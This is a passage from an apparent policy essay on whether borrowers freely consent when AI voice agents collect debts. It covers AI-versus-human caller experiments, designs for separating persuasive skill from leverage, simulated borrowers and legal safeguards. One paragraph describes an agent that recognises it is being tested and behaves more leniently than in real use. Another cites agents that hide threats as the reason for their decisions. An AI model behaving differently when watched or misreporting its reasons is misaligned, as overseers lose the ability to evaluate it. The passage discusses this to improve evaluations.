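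The lender's rules created two useful comparisons. When borrowers fell behind for at least the second time, those who owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less in remaining principal normally stayed with AI callers permanently. Those who owed slightly more went to human callers by the sixth day. A jump in repayment at that cutoff probably comes from the difference in callers.

The lender also ran a randomised experiment on 147,424 cases involving larger debts. Human callers handled half of them throughout. AI callers handled the other half until the fifth day and then passed them to humans. The table shows how much of the overdue amount each group had repaid, with later payments discounted for the delay.

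| Days overdue | Small debts, AI throughout | Small debts, humans by day 6 | Experiment, AI first | Experiment, humans throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The experiment gives the better picture of the first five days, because AI also made most of the early calls about small debts just above the cutoff. By day five, borrowers whom AI called were 12 points behind. Most of that gap disappeared within days of humans taking over the calls, but a little under one point remained a year later. For the small debts that AI kept handling, the gap grew to about 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

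Choi and colleagues then looked at the first call each borrower in the experiment answered on the second day. After talking to a human, 65 per cent promised to pay, compared with 44 per cent after talking to an AI. The lender's way of counting promises probably widens this gap, because a promise to a human counted if the borrower agreed to pay by the end of the next day, while a promise to an AI counted only if she agreed to pay the same day. But it does not explain why, by the end of the day of the call, 54 per cent of those who had promised a human had paid something, compared with 34 per cent of those who had promised an AI.

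This comparison is unusually informative about consent because every borrower faced a penalty for refusing. If only the lender's leverage had mattered, it should have made little difference who called. The caller evidently mattered a good deal, so what an agent says is worth examining even when the institution behind it is very powerful. But most borrowers paid within a month regardless of who called, and the comparison cannot show how many paid because of the late fees and the threat to their credit.

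Human and AI callers also used the lender's power somewhat differently. Humans phoned more often, 6.1 times on the second day against 4.8 for the AI, although Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer time between AI calls explains less than 2 points of that day's 9-point gap. Humans also made more calls to borrowers' "emergency contacts", who were typically parents and colleagues. These calls give the lender leverage because a borrower who refuses is embarrassed in front of people she knows.

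In April 2022 the lender stopped all callers from contacting these people before the fifth day. After the change, the repayment gap on day four fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Some of the human callers' apparent skill was therefore probably social pressure. However, the lender had also improved its AI a few months earlier, which may explain part of the fall.

### How far the callers have changed

The debts in this study date from April 2021 to late 2022, so the results do not show what current models can do. The AI callers had voices that people easily recognised as artificial. They sorted whatever a borrower said into one of seven categories, such as refusing to pay or claiming to have paid already, and replied from scripts. The lender upgraded the software five times, and the most effective upgrade raised repayment in the first five days by only 3 percentage points.

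Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) explain in *Following the Flow the Law Requires* that voice agents built on large language models now handle customer calls. But a better model does not always bring more freedom to persuade. Their agent for debt-collection calls in Thai may speak only sentences from an approved list. An agent restricted in this way could not produce the streams of new claims that helped AI to beat the debaters.

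More capable models may not favour the lender. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, found that such models tended to concede too much compared with human negotiators. They treat this as a fault and propose a way to correct it, so this advantage to borrowers may not last.

Developers also measure success in their own ways. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes DebtGPT, an agent trained to recover more money over time and to give borrowers a better experience, as scored by another AI model. In a check on 200 conversations, nearly 73 per cent of that model's scores were within a standard deviation of human scores. A high score may show that a conversation was pleasant, but a borrower can find it pleasant and still be afraid to refuse the agent.

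### Whether borrowers treat a machine differently

Even if a human caller and an AI caller have the same power behind them, a borrower may not believe that they do. She may think that a lender that leaves her debt to a machine is not serious about collecting it. The same threat would then worry her less when it came from the AI, and researchers would mistake the difference for a lack of persuasive skill. People may also feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which raises a similar problem. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it less unpleasant to behave badly in front of a machine than in front of a person.

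The data fit the idea that people feel less bound by a promise to an AI than by one to a human. Borrowers who promised a human caller that they would pay were about 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human without promising. Among borrowers called by an AI, the difference was 13 points. This doesn't prove the idea, because borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promised a human may have differed from those who promised an AI.

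Doubts about the lender's seriousness are a less convincing explanation for the lasting damage. Among borrowers who started with AI callers, 63 per cent missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60 per cent of the others, and they were still slightly more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues find it hard to believe that these borrowers still doubted the lender after nearly a year of human calls, and suspect that the AI had alienated them from the company. But such doubts could explain part of the large gap in the first five days.

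The two explanations have different implications for consent. If people feel less guilt towards a machine, a borrower can refuse an AI agent more easily, and her "yes" is a little more likely to be free. If she wrongly thinks that nothing will come of the machine's warning, she also feels less pressure, but she misjudges what will happen if she refuses. She may refuse a plan she would have wanted and then find that the lender has reported her.

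Telling people that a caller is an AI might produce either effect. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as successfully as proficient human callers when they didn't say they were AI. When they disclosed this at the start of the conversation, their success rate was 80 per cent lower. If 10 customers in 100 had accepted without the disclosure, only 2 would accept with it. Customers who were told also thought the caller knew less and had less empathy.

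Hackenburg and colleagues, however, cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. The findings may be compatible, because someone who learns that a sales call comes from a machine can hang up before hearing the offer, while someone who sees the label on a message can still read its argument. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2019.

Neither finding should be applied directly to debt collection. Customers in the sales experiment who hung up lost only the offer, while a borrower who hangs up still owes the money and may be reported to a credit bureau. Disclosure could therefore make an agent much less persuasive but leave the lender with most of its leverage. A lender that cites its disclosure as proof of free consent would need evidence that people who heard it refused more often.

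### What the studies imply for the borrower

No study here matches the borrower's call in the invented case, where she stood to lose something by refusing and gave up a legal claim by saying "yes". The experiments with debaters and fundraisers make it plausible that a well-informed agent could have changed her mind about the $300 in fees without threatening her. They cannot show that this agent did, particularly over the telephone.

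Suppose the lender replies that 60 per cent of borrowers accept the settlement, whether its AI agent or a human collector offers it. If the lender assigned borrowers at random, this would suggest that the agent is about as effective as the humans. It would not show that either group was free to refuse, because both heard the same warning about the credit bureau.

The Chinese data are also a reason to be careful with her spoken "yes". About two thirds of the borrowers whom the lender recorded as promising an AI caller that they would pay that day had paid nothing by the end of it. Some probably lacked the money, and others may have said whatever would end the call. Promising added little to their obligations, since they already owed the debt. But if the borrower said "yes" just to end the call, she may have lost her dispute by doing so. Before treating her answer as a decision to settle, an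 assessor should look for other signs that she meant it, such as a question about the waiver or a written confirmation from her after the call.

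## Designing an evaluation that separates persuasive skill from leverage

Researchers have to vary both the AI agent's words and the lender's power in the same experiment to find out how much each contributes to a borrower's agreement. The Chinese debt-collection experiment changed the caller but kept the penalties the same, and the debaters and fundraisers talked to people who could refuse freely. Researchers can't simply combine those results, because the people, requests and stakes were different.

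### Why the terms of a deal are not enough

It would be simpler to look at what the person got, since a bad deal suggests that someone pushed her into it. But a skilled agent and a powerful institution can produce the same bad deal. A standard economic model, developed from the work of the mathematician John Nash, shows why. In its generalised form, each side gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus, which is what the deal is worth beyond both outside options combined:

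*person's result* = *person's outside option* + (1 − *institution's share*) × *surplus*

Take a deal worth 1,000 in total. Without it, the institution would get 400 and the person 100, so the surplus is 500. If they split the surplus equally, she gets 350. The institution can push her down to 250 in two ways:

| | Person's outside option | Surplus | Institution's share | Person's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
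| Original deal | 100 | 500 | 0.5 | 350 |
| The institution makes refusal worse for her | −100 | 700 | 0.5 | 250 |
| The institution bargains for a larger share | 100 | 500 | 0.7 | 250 |

An assessor who knows only that the person got 250 cannot tell whether leverage or bargaining skill was responsible. Even the institution's share does not measure skill alone, because it reflects everything the outside options leave out, such as patience and custom. People's attitudes to money also affect the result. *Learning From a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2011) gives a formula for someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what she gets, so that she values each extra unit of money less than the last. With the original outside options and equal bargaining strength, she would get about 319 instead of 350.

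Chiappori and colleagues prove that if an observer knows neither how the two sides value their shares nor how they would fare without a deal, the Nash bargaining model can explain any division that wastes nothing. To learn more, the observer needs something that changes how one side would fare without a deal but not how much that side values the deal.

Researchers can supply this with an experiment that lowers her outside option from 100 to −100. If the two sides share the surplus equally, her result falls by 100. If the institution takes 0.7 of the surplus, it falls by 140, from 250 to 110.

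The formula helps in designing a test but is a poor measuring tool. In one laboratory experiment where everyone knew the outside options, people responded to changes in those options only about half as much as the formula predicts. AI agents also often make proposals that a person can only accept or refuse, so there may be no division to measure. Counting how many people accept under different conditions avoids both problems.

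### An experiment with four groups

The basic design needs four groups, all of which receive the same proposal. Two groups read a neutral notice that sets out the terms, and two talk to the AI agent. For one group of each pair, refusing is free, and for the other it is costly. Researchers assign people at random, so that the groups are alike on average before the experiment starts. The acceptance rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

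| | Refusing is free | Refusing is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral notice | 20% | 50% |
| AI agent | 32% | 74% |

When refusing carries no penalty, the agent gets 12 more acceptances per 100 people than the notice does, which measures its persuasive skill without leverage. When refusing carries a penalty, the agent gets 24 more than the notice. The penalty alone adds 30 acceptances per 100 people, which is the difference between the two groups that read the notice.

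Together, the agent and the cost raise acceptance by 54 points. Their separate effects add up to only 42, and the remaining 12 points are an interaction between them. It could arise because frightened people stay on the line longer, or because the agent mentions the cost just as they hesitate. A lender that tested its agent only on people who could refuse freely would find a 12-point effect, half of the 24 points the agent adds in real calls.

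Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the agent that the person would lose something by refusing. Telling it gives the more realistic result, because the agent can then use that loss in its arguments, as a lender's agent would. Withholding the information shows how much the agent's other arguments achieve.

Acceptance rates should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who hang up. Suppose 100 people can refuse the agent freely and another 100 would lose something by refusing. In the first group, 40 hang up and 32 of the remaining 60 accept (53 per cent). In the second, 5 hang up and 74 of the remaining 95 accept (78 per cent). Among people who finish the call, the threatened loss seems to raise acceptance by 25 percentage points. Among everyone assigned, it raises acceptance by 42 points, from 32 to 74 per cent. The first figure is too low because it leaves out people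 who refused by hanging up, most of whom were in the group that could refuse freely.

The choice of scale can reverse the interaction. In percentage points, the agent's effect is twice as large when people lose something by refusing. As a ratio, its effect is slightly smaller, since it multiplies acceptance by 1.48 when people lose something by refusing and by 1.6 when they lose nothing. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses the arguments for each scale. Percentage points seem better for judging consent, because each one represents one more person in every hundred who gave something up. An institution should choose its scale before it sees the results, or it could pick whichever makes its agent look gentler.

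### Dividing the credit

The agent's share of the 54-point rise depends on whether we add the agent or the cost first. If we add the agent first, the agent contributes 12 points and the cost 42. If we add the cost first, the cost contributes 30 and the agent 24. Averaging over both orders attributes 18 points to skill and 36 to leverage. These averages are called Shapley values.

The average splits the 12-point interaction equally between the agent and the cost. This equal split is a convention, because the extra acceptances appear only when both are present, and the data give no basis for dividing them.

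The Shapley value is useful when shares must add up, for instance when dividing a compensation bill between a lender and the company that built its agent. For most other purposes, it is better to estimate the effect of a particular change. A regulator considering a ban on reporting people for refusing should use the 42-point effect, because lenders would keep their agents. A lender that will continue reporting people and wants to know the effect of replacing its letters with an agent should use the 24-point effect.

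### How many people the test needs

A small experiment can detect the agent's effect and still miss the interaction. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at 5 per cent significance. This means that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

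*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect, and *V* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the groups in the comparison, where *p* is each group's acceptance rate. The 12-point skill effect involves only the two groups that can refuse freely, so *V* is 0.16 + 0.2176 = 0.3776, and each group needs about 206 people. The interaction is also 12 points, but it involves all four groups, so *V* rises to 0.82 and each group needs about 447 people, or 1,788 in total.

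With only 206 people per group, an experiment would miss the 12-point interaction slightly more than half the time, so a lender that reports "no significant interaction" from such an experiment has shown very little. Even with 447 per group, a measured interaction of 12 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 20. If the true interaction were 6 points, each group would need more than 1,800 people. A large lender can easily find that many borrowers, but a charity investigating the lender probably cannot, so a regulator may have to require the lender to run the test or share its data.

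### Letting people withdraw

After people have agreed, researchers can also remove any penalty for refusing and see who keeps the agreement. They should tell everyone who accepted, in all four groups, that cancelling now carries no penalty, and make cancelling equally easy for all of them.

Suppose 32 of 100 people accept the agent's proposal when refusing is free, and 24 of them keep it. When refusing is costly, 74 of 100 accept, and 26 of them keep it. The cost produced 42 extra agreements per 100 people, but only 2 of those remain. This would be strong evidence that fear of the cost was keeping the other 40 people in the agreement.

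The result is harder to interpret if 50 of the 74 keep the agreement. Some may have tried the plan and liked it. Others may not believe that the cost is gone, or may never have read the message. Inertia is a particular problem because keeping an agreement usually requires no action. Researchers can test for it by requiring a random half to choose "keep" or "cancel", while the other half stay in unless they act. If many more people leave when they have to choose, inertia was keeping them in.

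Cancellations can also overstate the original pressure. People regret choices they made freely, their circumstances change, and an argument that once convinced them may later seem weak. In the example, 8 of the 32 people who had been free to refuse later cancelled, and leverage cannot explain those cancellations.

The main comparison should be the share of everyone assigned to each group who still have an agreement after being offered the chance to cancel. People who accept when refusing would leave them worse off are a different mix from those who accept when it would not, so comparing cancellation rates only among those who accepted would undo the benefit of random assignment. The offer to cancel should come within days, to limit changes in people's circumstances, and should not come through the agent that persuaded them.

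### Changing the cost of refusing without harming people

A laboratory version can put a bonus at stake, since researchers should not endanger people's credit records to see how many give in. Each participant might get $10 and learn before joining that they could lose part of it. The agent then asks them to do twenty minutes of dull extra work, and in the costly condition anyone who refuses loses $4. Researchers can also vary the loss between $1 and $8 to see how quickly acceptance rises with it.

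Research participants must be free to leave, which makes it difficult to create leverage in an experiment. If they can leave with the whole bonus, they lose nothing by refusing the extra work. If they lose all their pay by leaving, the researchers are pressuring them to stay. A reasonable compromise is to pay everyone for their time and put only the bonus at risk. Even then, losing $4 of unexpected money is very different from losing a flat, so the experiment only measures how skill and leverage combine at low stakes.

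Another approach gives some participants a better outside option by offering them the same service from a rival supplier. The rival has to be good enough that participants would switch to it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) cites the "outside option principle", which holds that options a person would not credibly use are irrelevant. Participants may also need proof of the rival offer, since an agent can ignore a claim it cannot check.

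The best evidence would come from a lender that removes pressure from some of its borrowers. It could tell a random half that it will not report them while their disputes are open, and treat the rest as usual. The stakes would be real, and nobody would be worse off than under the lender's existing policy. This is acceptable only if that policy is lawful. If the loan contract bars reports during a dispute, the lender cannot keep threatening half its borrowers for the sake of a comparison.

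Sometimes an existing rule makes the comparison possible. A lender might report debts above $500 but not smaller ones, so researchers could compare borrowers who owe $490 with those who owe $510. The comparison works only if borrowers know the rule and nothing else changes at $500. The Chinese lender, for instance, switched from AI to human callers at a cutoff. That was useful for studying callers, but it would spoil a study of penalties at the same cutoff.

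### Using simulated people

Researchers can avoid harming anyone by having a language model play the borrower. They can then run thousands of conversations cheaply and test any threat. But the results apply to real borrowers only if the model responds to pressure as they would, and the evidence on this is discouraging.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had another model classify the real and simulated messages. The simulator closely matched customers who went on to buy. Customers who never bought showed resistance in 25.1 per cent of the sampled messages, but their simulated versions did so in 13.5 per cent. The simulated versions also seemed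 to be considering a purchase more often, in 40.1 per cent of messages compared with 21.9 per cent for the real customers.

Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the average error but did not fix the problem, because it made the simulated buyers too reluctant. One inference from Chen's results is that, in a test of leverage, simulators like these could produce too few refusals when refusing carries no penalty, which would hide part of a penalty's effect. However, the simulators exaggerated people's interest but produced almost no false purchases, so final acceptance rates might be less distorted than the conversations.

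A simulator can also refuse at a realistic rate but for the wrong reasons. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users' replies to an AI assistant. Real users objected after 20.5 per cent of the assistant's replies that challenged their position and 8.2 per cent of those that endorsed it. A GPT-based simulator objected after 27.1 per cent of replies of either kind. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

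When simulating users, two Claude models responded to being challenged much as real users did, but they objected far too often overall. A leverage test depends most on how much behaviour changes when the consequences of refusing change, so researchers should compare this change with that of real people for each simulator they use. A simulator playing a borrower who is unsure whether a $40 fee is legitimate should act unsure too.

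Even with random assignment, the wording of a message can change who the model is simulating, a problem Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person's life unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation. In their example, a health coach who uses technical language may lead the model to simulate a serious athlete, while a coach who talks in general terms may lead it to simulate someone less active. Similarly, a warning about a credit report might lead the model to simulate a poorer or more anxious borrower. The groups would then contain different people, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the change in character.

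Lin and colleagues recommend detecting this by asking simulated people about traits that the experiment could not have changed. If 40 per cent of those who can refuse freely say they rent their homes, compared with 60 per cent of those threatened with a report, the two conditions are simulating different populations. Researchers can reduce this difference by adding the trait to each person's description and using the same description in every condition. This worked best for traits relevant to both the treatment and the outcome, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made the bias worse.

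The choice of simulator can also change the results substantially. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the same AI agent on retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the agent's success rate by almost 9 points, three quarters of the invented 12-point skill effect. Acceptance rates should therefore come from real people, though simulated people are useful for finding faults in the agent, such as giving a false deadline, before it talks to anyone real.

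Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that AI agents that approved requests after explicit threats never gave the threats as their reason. An evaluation therefore can't rely on asking a simulated person why it agreed.

### When AI models bargain with each other

Bargaining studies offer some methods for separating skill from leverage, although most of these studies put AI models on both sides. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In six scenarios, the researchers gave one or both sides a strong or weak bargaining position. A weak buyer, for example, had a growing family and no other house in view.

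These differences had little effect on the models. With full details about the house, GPT-4o-mini agreed on a median price of $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano reached $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, although it held its position more firmly when it was strong. A test that used such models to play borrowers might suggest that threats hardly work, even though real borrowers would give in.

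The design also explains part of the result. The researchers described each side's alternatives in words but left the two price limits unchanged, so a model that used only the numbers had little basis for changing its price. They also varied time pressure together with the alternatives, so the scenarios could not separate their effects. Because the models were small and are now old, the result is more useful for designing a test than for understanding how current models bargain.

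*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each side's outside option before scoring a deal, then measures each side's share of what remains, the "pie". This distinguishes the two ways the institution could push the person down to 250 in the earlier example. She gets 30 per cent of the pie if it bargains for a larger share, but still gets 50 per cent if it makes refusal worse for her.

This makes the pie share a good measure of bargaining skill when the outside options are known, but a misleading one of fairness. The person who gets half the pie after the institution has damaged her outside option is still 100 worse off than before. A lender could truthfully report that its agent splits the pie equally with borrowers, even though the lender's own threats determine the size of the pie.

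Zhu and colleagues also separate a model's skill from the advantages of its role. When models negotiate with one another, each pair plays both roles, and a statistical model estimates skill after adjusting for role and for who speaks first. Trained business students took part, and GPT-5 matched or exceeded the human standard. In one exercise, however, the students always sold and the AI always bought, so that exercise alone cannot separate skill from role. The students also had little to lose by walking away, because the negotiation was only an exercise.

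In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) removed outside options "to isolate pure bargaining from exit-threat credibility". AI models acted as buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers instead varied patience, by telling the models how much each side's gains would shrink with every round of delay. After one more round, a side with a patience of 0.9 kept 90 per cent of a deal's value, while a side with 0.4 kept 40 per cent.

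Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in how the models divided the surplus, counting only the variation that the experiment's factors explained. This suggests that deadlines deserve as much attention as penalties. A borrower whose landlord will check her credit on Friday has little time to bargain, even if the lender's agent does not pressure her. But the 90 per cent figure depends on how widely Liang and Xu varied patience compared with the other factors, so it is not a general law. Similarly, doubling the cost of refusing in the four-group experiment would probably increase the share of the outcome attributed to leverage, even though the agent would be just as skilled.

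The same study's results are a reason to test the exact agent an institution will use. When models negotiated against copies of themselves with the same instructions, the buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 40 per cent for OpenAI's models to 70 per cent for Alibaba's. Restricting the models to numerical offers raised the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, so the wording affected the result even though the economic terms stayed the same.

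In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest never did. If a weak model plays the borrower, evaluators could mistake its poor arithmetic for the agent's persuasive skill.

### How a careful test can still mislead

The notice in the first two groups may not be neutral. If it carries the lender's name, some people will assume that refusing has consequences even when the notice states that it has none. Suppose a quarter of participants in these groups assume this and accept at the same 50 per cent rate as people for whom refusing does have consequences. If the overall rate is 20 per cent, only 10 per cent of the others accepted. The true effect of the consequences would then be 40 percentage points, not 30. Researchers should ask participants afterwards what they thought would happen if they refused, and could test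 a version of the notice from an independent organisation.

Unlike the notice, the agent can answer questions, so some of its 12-point advantage may come from helping people understand the proposal rather than from persuading them. A third version, in which an AI answers questions but makes no recommendation, would help separate the two effects. If 28 per cent of people accepted after talking to it, 8 of the 12 points would come from information or from the conversation itself. Refusing should also be equally easy in every version, or researchers may mistake the effect of an obstacle for persuasive skill.

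The same threat may be more believable from one messenger than from another. If people think there is a 90 per cent chance that a lender will act on the agent's warning, but only a 60 per cent chance that it will act on a letter, a $100 penalty has an expected cost of $90 with the agent and $60 with the letter. The agent would then seem more persuasive when refusing is costly, although it had only made the penalty seem more certain. To reduce this problem, the researchers can announce the penalty themselves in identical words before the notice or conversation begins, and ask people how likely they thought the penalty was. In a real call, however, making the threat believable may be part of what the agent does, so a lender should not use this correction to leave the agent's influence out of its report.

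The agent may also recognise the test. A model that detects invented names, unusually tidy account histories or a research platform might accept the first refusal in the test but ask four times in ordinary use. The researchers can run the test through the lender's normal calling system and compare the transcripts with real calls. If the agent repeats its request after 5 per cent of refusals in the test and 30 per cent in ordinary use, the test results do not represent its behaviour with real borrowers. The lender should have to repeat the test when it changes the model or its instructions.

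### What the test could show about the borrower

Suppose the lender in the invented case runs the four-group experiment on borrowers with similar debts and disputes, and gets the rates in the table. In the group whose conditions match the borrower's in that case, which heard the AI agent and faced a credit report for refusing, 74 of every 100 borrowers accepted. Without the threat of a report, 32 would have accepted. If the threat didn't make anyone refuse who would otherwise have accepted, then 42 of the 74, or about 57 per cent, accepted because of it.

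If the neutral notice had replaced the agent, 50 borrowers would have accepted, so on a similar assumption the agent was decisive for 24 of the 74, or about 32 per cent. Adding the two percentages would double-count the borrowers who would have refused if either the agent or the threat had been missing.

The 57 per cent figure would help her show that the threat was a significant cause of her agreement, which she has to prove for duress, but not that the threat was improper. It is also an average, and the threat's effect on her could have been much larger or smaller. If she was about to apply for a flat, the threat probably mattered more to her than to most borrowers. If the recording shows that she agreed before the agent mentioned the credit bureau, and she had no other reason to expect a report, the threat did not cause her agreement.

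## Protecting a person's ability to refuse

A person can refuse more freely if she loses less by refusing, if the AI agent puts less pressure on her while she decides, or if someone helps her. Reducing what she would lose should come first, because a week to think and a good adviser do little for someone who will still lose a flat if she says no.

### Removing the penalty

The simplest safeguard is a rule that an institution may not penalise someone for keeping a dispute open. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 sets such a rule for credit cards and similar accounts. A customer can dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the statement. Until the card company has dealt with the dispute, it may not report the disputed amount as overdue or threaten to do so. If the dispute is about something the customer bought, the company may also withhold payment from the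 shop while it investigates. Van Loo points out in *Consumer Agents* that this gives customers more power to assert their rights against shops.

The act does not cover an ordinary instalment loan, but a lender could apply the same rule to its own fees. At 10 per cent interest, waiting 30 days for $300 costs the lender about $2.50. Lenders may worry that borrowers will invent disputes to put off paying. The rule can limit such delays by protecting only the disputed amount, and only until someone has reviewed it.

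An institution can also offer the same benefit without the condition. The lender in the invented case could let the borrower repay the undisputed $900 at $75 a month and set aside the $300 in disputed fees. If it found after two months that the fees were valid, it could spread them over the remaining ten months, and she would pay $105 a month. She would no longer have to drop her dispute to get time to pay. This alternative must be as easy to get as the original plan, and any extra charge should reflect the lender's actual costs so that it doesn't penalize her for refusing.

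### Fewer requests and more time

Once a person has clearly refused, an agent should ask again only if it has something new to offer or tell her. Existing limits are looser. Under a federal rule that took effect in 2021, an American debt-collection firm is presumed to be harassing someone if it calls her about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or within seven days of talking to her about it. The rule does not cover lenders that collect their own loans. It also limits calls rather than requests, so an agent could ask five times in one call and stay within the limit.

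EU law on financial services sold at a distance offers only weak protection against repeated requests. Article 16e of a directive by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2023) lists three manipulative practices: making some choices more prominent, asking again after someone has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Each country must act against at least one of them, so it can choose not to restrict repeated requests. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make this article part of its general ban on manipulative interfaces.

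People can be given time to decide before or after they make an agreement. The same directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most financial contracts made at a distance, without paying a penalty or giving a reason. If the company never told the consumer about this right, the period does not expire. A company that gives her the terms less than a day before she is bound must also remind her, one to seven days after the contract, that she can withdraw. Companies that make contracts online must provide a withdrawal button or something similar.

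Such cooling-off rights seem to get little use, although good figures are scarce. Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), a survey of American businesses that had to offer them, found that customers rarely cancelled. The low rate does not show that customers had agreed freely, since inertia also keeps people in agreements. The European Commission must report by July 2030 on how the new EU rules, including the withdrawal button, have worked.

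It is also uncertain whether the EU cooling-off right covers a settlement in debt collection, because the directive applies mainly to the initial contract for a service and not to later dealings under it. And if cancelling the settlement brings back the threat of a credit report, the borrower is under the same pressure throughout the fourteen-day cooling-off period.

A waiting period before the agreement protects people who do nothing, because they are not bound until they act. But they can lose something they wanted. If only one borrower in four answers the lender's follow-up message, three quarters of those who wanted a repayment plan would lose it. The lender can avoid this by starting the plan at once and requiring confirmation only for the waiver of the dispute. A borrower who never replies would then keep both her plan and her dispute.

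### Independent advice on the *Etridge* model

The most detailed legal model of independent advice comes from *Etridge*, the House of Lords decision on undue influence. A bank cannot see what happens between a couple at home, so Lord Nicholls set out steps it must take to rely on a wife's guarantee of her husband's debts.

The bank first contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it will require written confirmation from her solicitor, and that this is meant to stop her from later disputing that she is bound. It asks her to choose the solicitor and may not go ahead until she replies. The bank then sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the husband's existing debt and the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan. This information is confidential, so the transaction cannot proceed unless the husband agrees to its release. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured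 her, it must tell her solicitor why.

The solicitor meets the wife without her husband and explains in plain language what the documents mean and what she could lose, such as her home. They discuss whether she could afford to pay if the business failed. The solicitor has to make clear that the choice is hers, and should ask whether she wants to negotiate different terms with the bank. The solicitor sends the confirmation only if she is content to go ahead. The solicitor cannot normally veto a bad bargain, but should stop acting for her if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

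A bank that follows these steps can usually enforce the guarantee even if the solicitor's advice was poor. This gives banks a strong reason to comply, but it also means the procedure can protect the bank better than the wife. Lord Nicholls warned that someone may fully understand a transaction and still act under another person's influence.

Much of the procedure could apply to an AI agent's call. Before asking the borrower to give up a claim, the agent would stop and send her the terms and the records of the disputed fees. She would choose an adviser, who would talk to her without the agent on the line. The lender would give the adviser the account history and disclose any doubts its staff had about the fees. The lender would not record a waiver or report a disputed amount until she or the adviser replied.

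An hour with a solicitor could easily cost more than the $150 that her dispute is worth on average, so a free debt-advice service would suit small claims better, and lenders may have to help pay for it. A more basic difficulty is that the lender itself applies the pressure here, whereas the bank in *Etridge* was guarding against pressure from the husband. An adviser can explain the credit report and perhaps negotiate, but cannot make the lender withhold the report, so independent advice is a useful addition to removing the penalty but a poor substitute for it.

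### The right to reach a human

The 2023 directive also gives consumers the right to request human help before they agree to a contract, if the company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a financial service. The directive's introductory text says this help should be free and available during business hours. After the contract is made, consumers have this right only "in justified cases", which may include major difficulties. Being two payments behind could qualify.

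The rules were due to apply from 19 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *Distance Marketing Reforms* (2026) notes that Ireland missed the December 2025 deadline and had still not published its legislation when the rules began to apply. Two weeks later, Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported that the Irish finance ministry was implementing them. A consumer generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so an Irish borrower may still have been unable to enforce the new right against a private lender.

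Wilson's article describes the right as covering shoppers in general, but the directive covers only financial services. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) found no EU right to deal with a human that applies across all sectors. Even in finance, where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular service, those rules apply instead, and a separate directive governs most consumer loans. A lender might also argue that an AI agent on the telephone is not an "online tool".

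A human agent may not act in the consumer's interest, either. In the Chinese debt-collection study, human callers got more borrowers to promise payment than AI callers did. The directive does not require the person to be able to change the terms, so a company could comply by transferring the call to someone who reads out the same conditions. The transfer is much more useful if that person can waive a fee, hold back a report or register a dispute, and earns no bonus for closing the settlement.

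### Agents that owe a duty to the user

A person could also have her own AI agent. It might request her account records, check each fee and keep refusing when she is tired of the argument. She would need to know that it was working for her. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), proposes treating the companies that develop and deploy agents as fiduciaries, people or organisations with a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. They would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she has delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. This duty would matter most in areas such as finance and health care.

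Amazon's shopping agent can buy from competing websites for a customer, but Amazon has reasons to steer her towards its own products and advertisers, and it does not tell her how the agent weighs them against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure would not solve this conflict of interest, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and another option to choose. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner circulated in June 2026, would require providers of such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

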